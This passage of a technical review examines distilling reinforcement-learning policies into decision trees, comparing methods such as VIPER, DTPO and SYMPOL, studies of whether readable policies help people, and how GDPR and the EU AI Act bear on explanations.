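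Swimmer is also a MuJoCo robot, but its tree lost nothing. Swimmer has eight inputs and two motors, whereas HalfCheetah and Walker2d each have 17 inputs and six motors. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves makes ten tests on the way to each leaf. If all ten are on one input, the tree can distinguish 1,024 levels of that input. If it divides them evenly, it can distinguish 32 levels of each of two inputs, four levels of each of five, or two levels of each of ten. It can't test all 17 inputs on the way to any leaf.

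Each leaf also stores one torque for every motor, so all the motors share the same splits, and a split that suits the front knee may be useless for the back hip. The tree's torques stay constant within a leaf and jump between leaves, whereas the network's change smoothly as the robot moves. A small error in torque leaves the leg slightly out of position when the tree makes its next decision.

Some of the loss may come from the copying procedure. Ringer and Tokic describe fitting their trees to the teachers' own runs, without DAgger. Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger clearly beat one-off copying on MuJoCo robots.

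In 2018, VIPER's HalfCheetah tree kept a much larger share of its teacher's return than the 2026 tree did, with 4,014 against the teacher's 4,189, or 96%. But it had 9,757 nodes, or about 4,900 leaves, nearly five times the limit in the 2026 study. Its teacher was also far less capable, and the 2026 tree had the higher return, assuming the two versions of the simulator score alike. The share of return that a tree keeps therefore depends as much on the teacher as on the tree, and a slower, simpler gait is presumably easier to copy.

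### What pruning cost

Ringer and Tokic then tried to make their trees small enough to read. They devised a pruning method that counts how often test runs reach each node, removes a batch of the least-used nodes and measures the return again. If the return has fallen too far, the method restores the batch and tries each half separately. This check protects rarely used but vital branches only if the test runs include situations that need them.

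The method did better on most tasks than cutting the tree at a fixed depth or removing splits from nearly uniform groups. On the pole task, it reduced the tree to six leaves without losing performance. These are some of the steps for LunarLander with continuous thrust:

| Leaves | Return | Share of teacher's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 | 89.8% |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 | 83.2% |
| 126 | 163.5 ± 149.8 | 62.1% |
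| 121 | 136.8 ± 157.8 | 51.9% |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 | 78.4% |
| 31 | 168.2 ± 157.2 | 63.9% |

Cutting the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32 lowered its return by only 13%, which is a good trade for anyone who wants to read it. However, the return was much lower at some sizes in between, and removing a single leaf from the 32-leaf tree lowered it by 38 points. Returns vary so much that some of these jumps are probably luck. An engineer who picks the best-scoring tree from a long list will tend to pick a lucky one, and should test it again on fresh runs.

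### A pendulum that chatters

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026) tried to improve the tree by giving it a better input. The task was to balance a pole on a cart with a force that can take any value from −3 to 3, and the teacher was an actor-critic network.

Suppose the right rule is to push right whenever the pole's angle plus half its angular velocity is above zero. On a chart of angle against velocity, the boundary is a diagonal line. A tree that tests one input at a time can only draw horizontal and vertical lines, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, and every extra stair costs a split. Al-Tamari and Kadour therefore added an input called pole urgency:

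urgency = angle + K × angular velocity

Here K is a constant that sets how much weight velocity gets. A single test on urgency produces the whole diagonal boundary. They also added random noise to the teacher's actions while recording, so that the data would include recoveries from near-falls. This serves much the same purpose as DAgger, but the mistakes in the data depend on the noise rather than on the tree's own weaknesses.

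Al-Tamari and Kadour judged the tree mainly by whether it kept the pole up when it was in control. Like its teacher, it did so for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 runs. But the teacher held the pole almost still, while the tree rocked it from side to side and kept reversing the force at high frequency. This chattering could wear out the motor on real hardware, but it doesn't lower the return, which gives one point per step. Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output but haven't yet tried it.

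They claim to have proved that the motion stays bounded, but 50 simulated runs are not a proof. They also report that the pole swings between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, which conflicts with the rule that a run ends when the angle passes 0.209. They have no tree without the urgency input for comparison, so it is unclear how much that input helped. Vos and Verwer balanced the pole in the standard task, which allows only a push left or right, using a tree with no special input and only four leaves, whereas a tree of depth 7 can have 128.

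Engineered inputs like this one would be harder to find for a walking robot, because the useful combinations involve several joints and change each time a foot touches the ground.

### Seconds and bytes as measures of readability

Ringer and Tokic measure a tree's readability by its number of leaves. Neural networks have no equivalent, so Kohler and colleagues use two measures that apply to any policy. They use the time to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing a single decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

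Both measures depend on how the program is written. A library can multiply large matrices in one fast call, which hides most of the work. When Kohler and colleagues timed policies written that way, policies of the same type took almost the same time, even if one had many times more parameters than another. Larger trees scored worse than small ones only after they rewrote the policies in plain Python.

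Trees took less time than networks to compute an action, but a small network could be smaller than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best compromise between return and either time or size was a small network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. Fairly simple policies could reach the researchers' HalfCheetah target of 3,000, about a third of what Ringer and Tokic's teacher scored. None of the policies they tried solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how long a good policy takes to compute an action.

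These measures probably don't capture readability. Kohler and colleagues defend them by noting that they agree with earlier studies of human readers, which found, for example, that trees are easier to understand than equations. But Kohler and colleagues tested no readers, and agreement on broad types of model doesn't show that the measures can rank two particular trees. Renaming an input from "s[2]" to "pole_angle" makes a program easier to read but increases its size in bytes. Multiplying two decimals is harder than comparing them for a person, but about equally easy for a computer. The measures are more useful as a fair comparison of speed and memory.

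### Splitting only when the return improves

A tree of limited size can also learn from rewards alone. *Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) starts with a single leaf that stores one Q-value per action. As the tree acts, each leaf also tracks the Q-values on either side of several possible splits. A leaf is split only if the expected return would rise by more than a threshold, which falls slowly until a split happens and then resets.

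The queue example shows why this helps. If all six queue lengths are equally common, always waiting is worth 5.83 on average. Least squares splits after a queue length of 3, but waiting is the better action on both sides, so the split doesn't improve the return. A split after 5 lets the tree restart the server when the queue length is 6, which raises the average to 6. Conservative Q-improvement would choose this split.

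On a task where a robot moves around obstacles to a goal, Roth and colleagues' trees averaged 20 nodes and a return of −18.6. An older method that splits to represent Q-values more accurately averaged 194 nodes and −75.7. Roth and colleagues didn't compare their trees with trees copied from a teacher. Their method can't revise a split, so an early mistake stays in the tree.

### Asking questions as actions

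*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes CUSTARD, a method in which a neural network builds the tree. CUSTARD hides the state from the policy and adds actions that reveal information about it. In the leaking-server example, the policy starts each minute with only the bounds 0% and 100% on memory use. It can test whether memory use exceeds 50%, which incurs a small penalty. If so, the bounds narrow to 50% and 100%, and the policy can test again, wait or restart the server. The bounds reset after it waits or restarts.

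Because the policy's only input is the bounds, its questions and actions form a decision tree. A program can write out the tree by following both answers to every question. The tree matches the network's learned policy exactly, so the engineer can discard the network without any loss.

Topin and colleagues compared CUSTARD with VIPER on three small tasks. Both methods produced trees of depth 2 that were perfect or almost perfect at balancing a pole for 200 steps. On a task that required making items in the right order, CUSTARD's trees were about four levels deep and VIPER's about six, with almost the same return.

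The third task, PotholeWorld, is a road with three lanes. The first lane is slow but safe. The other two give more reward but have potholes, so getting the highest return requires weaving between lanes. A shallow tree can't store all the lane changes. VIPER's trees copied the weaving anyway and hit potholes, while CUSTARD's trees stayed in the slow lane when the depth limit was tight. A teacher trained without the size limit gives the tree the wrong plan to imitate here, because the best small policy isn't a simplified version of the best large one.

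The researchers designed PotholeWorld to have this property, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does. CUSTARD also makes learning harder, because the network has to learn which tests to use in the tree as well as which actions to take.

### How DTPO improves a tree

Vos and Verwer trained their 16-leaf trees with DTPO (Decision Tree Policy Optimization), which avoids the problem that a tree's output doesn't change smoothly. It calculates how the action probabilities should change in each recorded state, then uses CART to grow a new tree that predicts the changed probabilities.

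1. The tree starts as a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
2. It controls the system for 10,000 steps, choosing actions at random according to its probabilities.
3. A neural network estimates how good each state is. From this and the rewards, the program calculates the advantage of each action taken, meaning how much better it turned out than expected.
4. For each recorded state, the program raises the probability of the action taken if its advantage was positive, and lowers it if it was negative.
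5. CART fits a new regression tree to these adjusted probabilities. The new tree replaces the old one if it improves the training objective.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat 1,500 times. Every tenth round, the program tests a copy that always takes the likeliest action, and at the end it returns the best copy.

Suppose the server's tree still has one leaf, with 50% for each action. In one minute with 90% memory use it restarts the server, and the advantage is 1. In another minute with 40% memory use it also restarts, and the advantage is −1. In step 4, the logarithm of each action's probability changes by:

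change for action b = advantage × ((1 if b is the action taken, otherwise 0) − probability of b)

If the step size is 1 and each state counts separately, the log probability of restarting at 90% memory rises by 0.5 and that of waiting falls by 0.5. After scaling to add up to 1, the probabilities are 73% for restarting and 27% for waiting. At 40% memory, they are reversed. CART separates these two targets with a threshold on memory use, without a teacher having labelled either state. If restarting at high memory has the same advantage in the next round, its probability rises to 82%.

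Gradient boosting also fits trees to small corrections, but it keeps all the earlier trees. DTPO keeps only the newest, so that tree has to contain everything learned so far. If a batch included no leaks, the new tree could lose the rules for handling them. This is why each round needs so many steps, and Vos and Verwer recommend 50,000 for harder tasks.

### DTPO against VIPER

VIPER trained its trees to copy the DQN, and DTPO trained its trees without a teacher. With trees limited to 16 leaves, VIPER had the higher average return on 10 of 17 tasks and DTPO on the other 7, but each average comes from only three training runs. The results on individual tasks are more informative than this count, especially when compared with those of the two kinds of network.

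| Task | DQN | VIPER | DTPO | Policy-gradient network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 306 | 367 | 494 | 493 |
| Pendulum with two actions | −154 | −207 | −628 | −149 |
| Large icy maze | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Crossing a 3D grid | 0.00 | 0.00 | 49.30 | 53.20 |
| Tiger hunting an antelope | 0.19 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

VIPER inherited its worst failures, on the 3D grid and the tiger game, from its teacher. A policy-gradient network did well on both, and an engineer could have distilled that network into a tree instead. These results are a reason to choose the teacher carefully, but they are little evidence for or against using one.

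Noughts and crosses is better evidence for training the tree directly. The DQN played almost perfectly, but its 16-leaf copy scored much worse than the tree that DTPO trained. The pendulum is the opposite case, since both networks did well but DTPO failed. VIPER also did better on this task with 8 leaves. With 128 leaves, VIPER and DTPO performed about equally overall.

### SYMPOL: no loss in copying, some in training

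*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) introduced SYMPOL, which adjusts one tree gradually instead of regrowing it. When the tree acts, each test sends the state strictly left or right, as in any ordinary tree. During training, the program treats the tests as smooth so that it can calculate which way to move the thresholds. The engineer can therefore deploy the trained tree as it is, whereas the soft trees for heat pumps had to be converted at the end.

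Marton and colleagues compared it with VIPER trees of two depths:

| Task | SYMPOL | VIPER, depth 5 | VIPER, depth 8 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 457 | 480 | 500 |
| Swinging up a jointed arm | −80 | −77 | −75 | −72 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −200 | −169 | 241 |
| Grid with a gap in a lava wall | 0.953 | 0.456 | 0.801 | 0.760 |

SYMPOL's trees averaged about 50 nodes on the control tasks. Depth-8 trees trained to copy a teacher with plain DAgger averaged 292 nodes and did about as well as VIPER's. So VIPER's weights added little for small trees, although they mattered a great deal for the large ones on Pong. VIPER's perfect score on the pole task in 2018 was for 200 steps, while these tests last 500.

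The copies' scores also depended on how the teacher was trained. Marton and colleagues trained another network for the pole task with a less stable method. It also achieved a perfect return, but depth-8 trees copied from it scored 223, compared with 476 for those copied from the first network. Green and Sheppard found the same pattern with their DQNs. A directly trained tree avoids this problem because it has no teacher.

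SYMPOL's advantage in LunarLander is less impressive than it looks. Marton and colleagues describe SYMPOL as free of information loss, but this only means that nothing is lost after training. Its tree still scored 298 points below the network. Ringer and Tokic's copied tree scored 233 on the same task. Their pruned tree scored 206 on the continuous version with 32 leaves, slightly more than SYMPOL's average of about 28 leaves. The studies used different teachers and amounts of training, and pruning let Ringer and Tokic choose from many trees. Even so, a small tree can evidently land the spacecraft well, and copying produced one when direct training did not.

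Marton and colleagues themselves doubt that SYMPOL suits tasks governed by physical relationships. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) likewise recommends trees mainly for tasks with categorical inputs, such as whether the next square contains lava.

### Boosted trees without a teacher

A larger ensemble of trees can represent more than one small tree can. *Gradient Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal, 2024) adds a new tree of depth 4 at every training update, fitted to the change that would improve the policy. Each leaf stores the action preferences and an estimate of the state's value, so the method needs no neural network even during training.

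The ensembles beat neural networks on most grid-world and simulated football tasks and roughly matched them on classic control. They were also less sensitive to random noise in the inputs. They did worse than the networks on most Atari games when the input was the console's raw memory, where the meaning of one number often depends on others.

Every update adds a tree to the ensemble, so a run with 5,000 updates produces 5,000 trees. The network card that ran NVIDIA's congestion control had room for ten. Fuhrer, Tessler and Dalal suggest pruning or compressing the ensemble, but they leave this to future work. An engineer with a small chip might end up using the full ensemble as a teacher for a smaller one.

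### Whether a tree needs a teacher

DTPO and SYMPOL both balance a pole reliably, which direct training couldn't do in 2018, so a tree doesn't need a teacher for small tasks. A teacher can even make the result worse if the tree is too small to copy the teacher's policy. But the main comparisons for these methods don't include HalfCheetah or Walker2d, the robots on which copying lost the most. Having too few leaves would also limit a directly trained tree, but it could at least learn a gait that suits its size.

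Methods that train a tree without a teacher also use neural networks. DTPO and SYMPOL use one to estimate the value of states, and CUSTARD's policy is a network until the end of training. Training without a teacher also saves little experience. DTPO used about 15 million steps per task, and VIPER used about 14.7 million, of which 10 million went into training the DQN. DTPO usually finished within two hours and VIPER took up to eight, but Vos and Verwer hadn't optimised their code, and most of VIPER's time also went into the DQN. An engineer who already has a good network has already done most of VIPER's training, and can copy the network into a tree first and train a tree directly only if the copy isn't good enough.

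## What people do with a policy they can read

People can read a small tree, whether it was copied from a network or trained directly. An operator may want to know why a server restarted at 3 a.m., and a customer may want to know why a company's software turned them down. Engineers often cite these needs when they replace a network with a tree, but few studies have tested whether the tree helps operators or customers.

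### Five tasks for a readable policy

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying Deep Learning in Networking*, explain why network operators distrust neural networks. Operators can't tell why a neural network made a decision, predict how it will behave in new conditions, or easily combine it with what experts already know.

Their example is DeepRM, a neural network that schedules computing jobs. When they made one job in the queue slightly shorter, DeepRM ran it first, although the other order was still better. The average slowdown was 4.95 instead of 4.3. Zheng and colleagues found this fault by changing an input at random and watching what the network did, so they didn't need a readable policy. The same is true of many tasks that people give as reasons for wanting a tree:

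| Task | What logs and tests provide | What a served tree adds |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | Performance in the situations tested | The complete policy, if it is small enough to read or prove things about |
| Diagnosis | The inputs behind a bad decision, and which changes reverse it | The exact thresholds involved |
| Manual fix | Evidence that the fix works | A single test or leaf to edit |
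| Explaining one decision | The inputs, the action and the result of trying other inputs | The whole calculation |
| Handover to new staff | Examples of typical behaviour | A written policy, if it is short |

A tree is most useful for fixing a policy by hand, as when adding a single test repaired the toy Pong tree. The evidence that it helps with diagnosis is mixed. Reading a tree helped to show why a badly chosen reward had produced a poor job scheduler, but counting actions was enough to find the bitrates that Pensieve neglected. A tree can still save some work. Zheng and colleagues had to vary a particular job's length and plot the response to find that one unit inside DeepRM responded to that length only between 5 and 15 time steps. A tree would list such thresholds directly.

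There is less evidence about handover than about the other uses of a readable policy. A new engineer can read that the tree restarts the server above 80% memory use, but not why the limit is 80%. Someone who wrote such a rule by hand could usually explain the limit. CART picked this one because it best separated the examples in a log, so to find that out the new engineer also needs the log, the reward and the simulator.

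### Rudin's argument against explaining with a second model

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to the common practice of keeping an unreadable model in use and fitting a simpler one to explain it. If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original, so the explanation must be wrong somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a reader who can't tell which ones has little reason to trust any of them.

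One of the explanatory trees in *ReShap* gave a different action from its DQN in 22% of LunarLander states. Software could compare the two actions and withhold the explanation when they differ, which would remove the most obvious errors.

An explanation can give the right action for the wrong reason. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that this doesn't follow. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only the other two.

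A tree can mislead an operator in the same way. Suppose memory use and queue length nearly always rise together on a server, and the network responds only to queue length. CART may split on memory use because that separates the logged examples slightly better. The tree then agrees with the network almost everywhere in the log, but an operator who reads it will watch the wrong metric. The mistake shows up only when memory use and queue length stop rising together, for example after someone installs more memory.

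Rudin's objection doesn't apply to a served tree, because the tree is the model in use. If it splits on memory, then memory really does determine the action. But the path through the tree can't show whether the action was sensible. Rudin distinguishes explaining how a model works from explaining how the world works, and the path explains only how the model works.

An explanatory tree also gives engineers two models to debug. For example, anyone who used the gear-shift tree to explain its network would have blamed the network for the odd shift to gear 5, when only the tree had that fault.

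Rudin advises building a readable model from the start, since this often doesn't reduce accuracy. A model with three rules, based on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. But Rudin's evidence comes mostly from single predictions based on a table of meaningful inputs, so it is weak evidence for how well readable models would control walking robots, where trees trained to copy a policy lost about half of the return.

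### What an explanatory tree is still good for

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) accept that an explanation fitted afterwards may not reflect how the original policy decides, but argue that it only has to be faithful enough to be useful. People predict what other people and even pets will do from rough ideas of how they think, and these predictions are often good enough to plan around. Lipton (2016) likewise argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that an explanation can be informative without revealing a model's inner workings.

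A tree that copies the network imperfectly can still help an engineer find faults in the policy. If a branch looks wrong, the engineer can run the network in the states that the branch covers. If the network makes the same mistake there, the fault is real, however badly the tree copies the network elsewhere.

Even if the tree has no odd branches, the network may still have a fault, either in states where the tree disagrees with it or in behavior that pruning removed from the tree. An explanatory tree can therefore help an engineer find a fault but can't show that the network has none. It is also less useful to a customer or a judge, who has no simulator in which to test it. Rudin suggests calling such models summaries of predictions instead of explanations, which would at least warn these readers.

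### Simulatability and the thousand-leaf tree

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. Like Kohler and colleagues, Lipton distinguishes between following one path through a tree and reading the whole tree.

In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, following one decision takes ten comparisons, which a patient person can do in a minute. Reading the whole policy means reading 1,023 tests, which takes 85 minutes at five seconds each, and the reader then has to remember how the tests fit together. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. A full tree with only eight leaves already has seven tests. Lipton concludes that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

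Researchers now usually measure simulatability by how well people predict a model's output when given an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two versions. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees one worked example and predicts what the model would do if the input were different.

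A large tree makes it easy to trace why a decision was made, but hard for a person to see what the decision would have been under different conditions. Suppose the tree restarted a server because memory use was above 80%, the queue was above 50 and there were fewer than ten errors, and an operator wants to know what it would have done at 75% memory use. The path shows only that the tree would have taken a different branch. If memory was the first test in a balanced tree of 1,024 leaves, the answer is in one of the 512 leaves on the other side. A program can find it instantly, but it could just as easily run the original network at 75%.

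The inputs also have to mean something. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each part has an intuitive explanation, which excludes models with anonymous inputs. The LunarLander trees in *ReShap* meet this standard, since one of them starts by checking the lander's vertical speed. The trees for the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man fail it because their inputs are 16 numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. The top test in one tree is whether feature 13 exceeds 0.81, so a person can follow every step without learning anything about how the agent plays.

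### Clear formulas and missed mistakes

The largest experiments on whether readable models help people used a simple formula instead of a tree. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

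In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, which made that model the most simulatable by the usual definition. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model without its formula, even though following the model more closely would have improved their estimates.

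More worryingly, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting its mistakes. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a made-up apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Those who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than those who couldn't. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, they also made larger errors than people who saw only the prediction. A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave much the same results.

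The last two experiments suggest that the formula distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms, and that this can be remedied. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those shown the formula then corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that certain apartments were unusual, and the harm from showing the formula essentially disappeared.

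The participants were members of the public recruited online, and control engineers might have done better. But the formula was simpler than nearly any distilled tree, so there is no obvious reason to expect people to miss fewer mistakes with a tree. An operator's screen should probably flag unusual states as well as show the path. A tree makes a crude check easy, because each leaf can store the number of training examples that reached it. The trees in *ReShap* are printed with this number, and one leaf for Ms. Pac-Man covers 76,141 examples, of which 99.7% have the same action. A leaf with only 12 examples would deserve a warning. However, unusual states can still reach a leaf with many examples, because many leaves have no upper or lower limit on some inputs.

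### Teammates who could see the robot's tree

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested trees with people who had to work alongside the policy. In Minecraft, a robot gathered and crafted materials while a person built a house. The robot's policy consisted of trees with four leaves each, which the researchers had designed by hand as stand-ins for learned ones.

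In the first study, 48 people watched three games of about ten minutes each. One game had no explanation, one showed a short phrase describing what the robot was doing, and one showed the robot's trees with the current path highlighted. Each game stopped every two minutes for questions. Both kinds of explanation helped people understand the robot's current decisions, but only the trees significantly improved their predictions of what it would do next.

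The second study tested whether this understanding was useful. Thirty people built the house with the robot's help, as fast as they could. The researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices by how fast they had built a house alone. Novices finished significantly faster with the short phrase than with no explanation, but not with the trees. Experts were slower with explanations than without, and slower still when the screen showed a second tree for the robot's guess about what the person was doing.

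The groups were small, and the researchers split them only after looking at the data. Even so, trees with just four leaves were too much to read during a game. An operator investigating a past failure has more time, so the first study may be a better guide to diagnosis and the second to live supervision.

People's opinions of the robot didn't indicate whether the trees helped them. Participants as a whole rated the robot with visible trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data and similarly found that people's ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether it helped them anticipate the model's output. Surveys in which operators say they like or trust a tree are therefore weak evidence that it helps them.

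A newer trial used a learned policy, but not a tree. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), 38 people played the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with an agent that first picks a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and then carries it out. Some players saw the agent's current subtask as text, some heard it spoken, and some got no explanation. Players with explanations averaged 114 points and players without them averaged 125, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a trial this small.

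Spoken explanations also weakened players' sense of partnership with the agent. Players who heard explanations rated it 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who had none. Fernandes and Sardinha think this happened because the agent reconsidered its subtask at every step. One player complained that the agent kept announcing one thing and then doing another.

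The announcements were accurate when the agent made them, so this problem differs from the one Rudin describes. It would also affect a served tree. The path through the tree gives the true reason for the current action, but a small change in the inputs can lead to a different leaf a moment later. The pendulum tree that constantly reversed its force could have supplied a correct explanation for every reversal, but those explanations would not have helped an operator predict its next move.

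### Turning a path into a sentence

Zhang and colleagues tried to make decision-tree paths easier to use by having a language model put them into words. They first copy an agent's policy into a tree with DAgger. When somebody asks about an action, a program finds the path that led to it and puts the tests on that path into a prompt, which the language model uses to write a short explanation.

The researchers tested the method mainly on a simulated rescue team, in which an engineer robot clears rubble and a medic robot treats the people underneath. The robots followed hand-written policies, so the researchers knew the robots' real goals. One policy explored every room before clearing any rubble, but some of its moves were the same ones a robot that cleared rubble immediately would have made. For those moves, GPT-4 identified the exploring robot's strategy 90% of the time when it had the path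 through the decision tree. Without the path it never did, because it assumed that a rescue robot's goal would be to clear rubble.

In one study, 29 participants predicted a robot's next move, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4.0 times as high with a language model's explanation as with none, and 18.1 times as high as with the same decision path written out by a fixed template.

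Suppose people are right half the time without an explanation (odds of 1 to 1). They would then be right 80% of the time with the language model's version (odds of 4 to 1), but only 18% of the time with the bare path (4 divided by 18.1, or odds of about 0.22 to 1). These percentages depend on the assumed starting figure of one half, and the comparison between the bare path and no explanation is indirect. Still, the ratios suggest that people predicted the robot better with a sentence based on the tree's tests than with no explanation, and worse when they read the tests themselves.

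That result is encouraging for language models, but it weakens the idea that a tree is self-explanatory. People may not notice when the generated sentences are wrong, however. Participants had to mark any false statements in the explanations, and their marks bore no significant relation to the statements that were actually false. Some liked explanations that they knew didn't fit the robot's strategy, because the explanations could have been true of another robot. GPT-4 and the other models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones would probably make fewer false statements. But even when the served policy is a tree, a sentence explaining its decision can be wrong, so an operator's screen should keep the decision path available beside the sentence.

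A path also covers only one decision. When a robot was about to complete its current goal, GPT-4 often couldn't predict from the path what the robot would do afterwards. For the robot that cleared rubble immediately, GPT-4's predictions in this situation were right only 40% of the time.

### Studies of distilled trees

Two of the studies that distilled networks for Atari games also asked people to read the trees. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and *ReShap* recruited 50 people. Both gave participants a Ms. Pac-Man tree and some game states, asked which action the tree would choose, and then asked how much they trusted it.

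Both tasks test whether people can follow a path through a tree, which is the easiest form of simulatability. Neither required anyone to find a fault, repair the policy or predict its behaviour without the tree in front of them. *ReShap* also prints its trees cut off at a depth of three but reports scores for the full trees, so the printed trees only approximate the policies that earned those scores. The paper's four questions for participants use inputs in the thousands, while the inputs in its worked examples for the same game are all below 13, so participants may have read a different tree altogether.

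*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) offers a better design for future trials, although its explanations don't come from trees. It randomly assigned 70 people without AI expertise to receive explanations or not, and asked them what had caused an agent to fail. No published trial seems to have given operators either a distilled tree or the usual logs and measured how quickly they found a fault. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* acknowledges that leaf count is only a proxy for readability and that controlled studies with people are still needed.

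### A phone contract in Austria

People affected by a decision may have a legal right to an explanation, whether or not it helps them. The leading European case involved a credit score rather than reinforcement learning. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient.

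The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the company told the woman little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data about her equal weight. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had met its obligation.

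A second Austrian court then asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value the woman received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the woman could check that the information was accurate.

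On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a company must explain about an automated credit decision. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It could also be appropriate to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because it is neither concise nor easy to understand.

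Serving a tree would make much of this easier. Suppose the tree refuses a contract because the applicant has had more than one late payment in the past year and has lived at the same address for less than two years. The company can state those two facts, and each threshold marks the edge of the kind of interval the expert wanted. A program can also find what would have changed the result by searching for the nearest leaf that accepts the contract, much as Bastani and colleagues measured how far Pong's inputs could shift. It might report that one fewer late payment would have been enough.

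An explanatory tree would fit poorly with the ruling's words "actually applied", because its path describes a procedure that the company didn't use and may name different data from those that determined the score. Testing the network itself with altered data could still show what would have changed the result. The ruling doesn't discuss either kind of tree, so this is an inference from its wording.

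Even if the company runs the tree itself in production, it would still have to write a short explanation for the customer, because sending a tree with 2,000 leaves would amount to handing over an algorithm. A points table or a small formula could serve equally well. In a case like this one, the tree would also cover only half of the decision, since the credit agency produces the score and the phone company decides how to use it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that under an earlier ruling, producing the score can itself count as an automated decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it.

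A company may also be more reluctant to disclose a tree, because a competitor can copy it by reading it. Rudin regards the profit companies make from secret models as a major obstacle to readable ones. Under the ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law can't give trade secrets a blanket exemption from disclosure.

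The right covers significant decisions about people that software makes on its own. Policies that control heat pumps or network cards don't make such decisions, so the right would apply to few of the policies that engineers have distilled into trees so far.

### The AI Act's duties in December 2026

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including some that assess people's credit or select job applicants. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires human oversight. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. None of these articles requires a decision tree or any other particular kind of model.

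As of December 2026, the first two duties don't yet apply. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, including credit-assessment systems. According to the law firm VdA, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products or serving as their safety components.

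The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear, because the article is in a different chapter from the high-risk requirements. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. If software refuses someone a phone contract today, the GDPR is the safer basis for demanding an explanation.

Article 14 seems to be the duty that a readable policy suits best. It calls for the people in charge to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, and be aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output. The apartment experiments suggest that showing people how a model works can make that tendency worse. A company that deploys a tree to meet this duty should therefore test whether its own staff catch the tree's mistakes, and whether seeing the tree helps them catch more.
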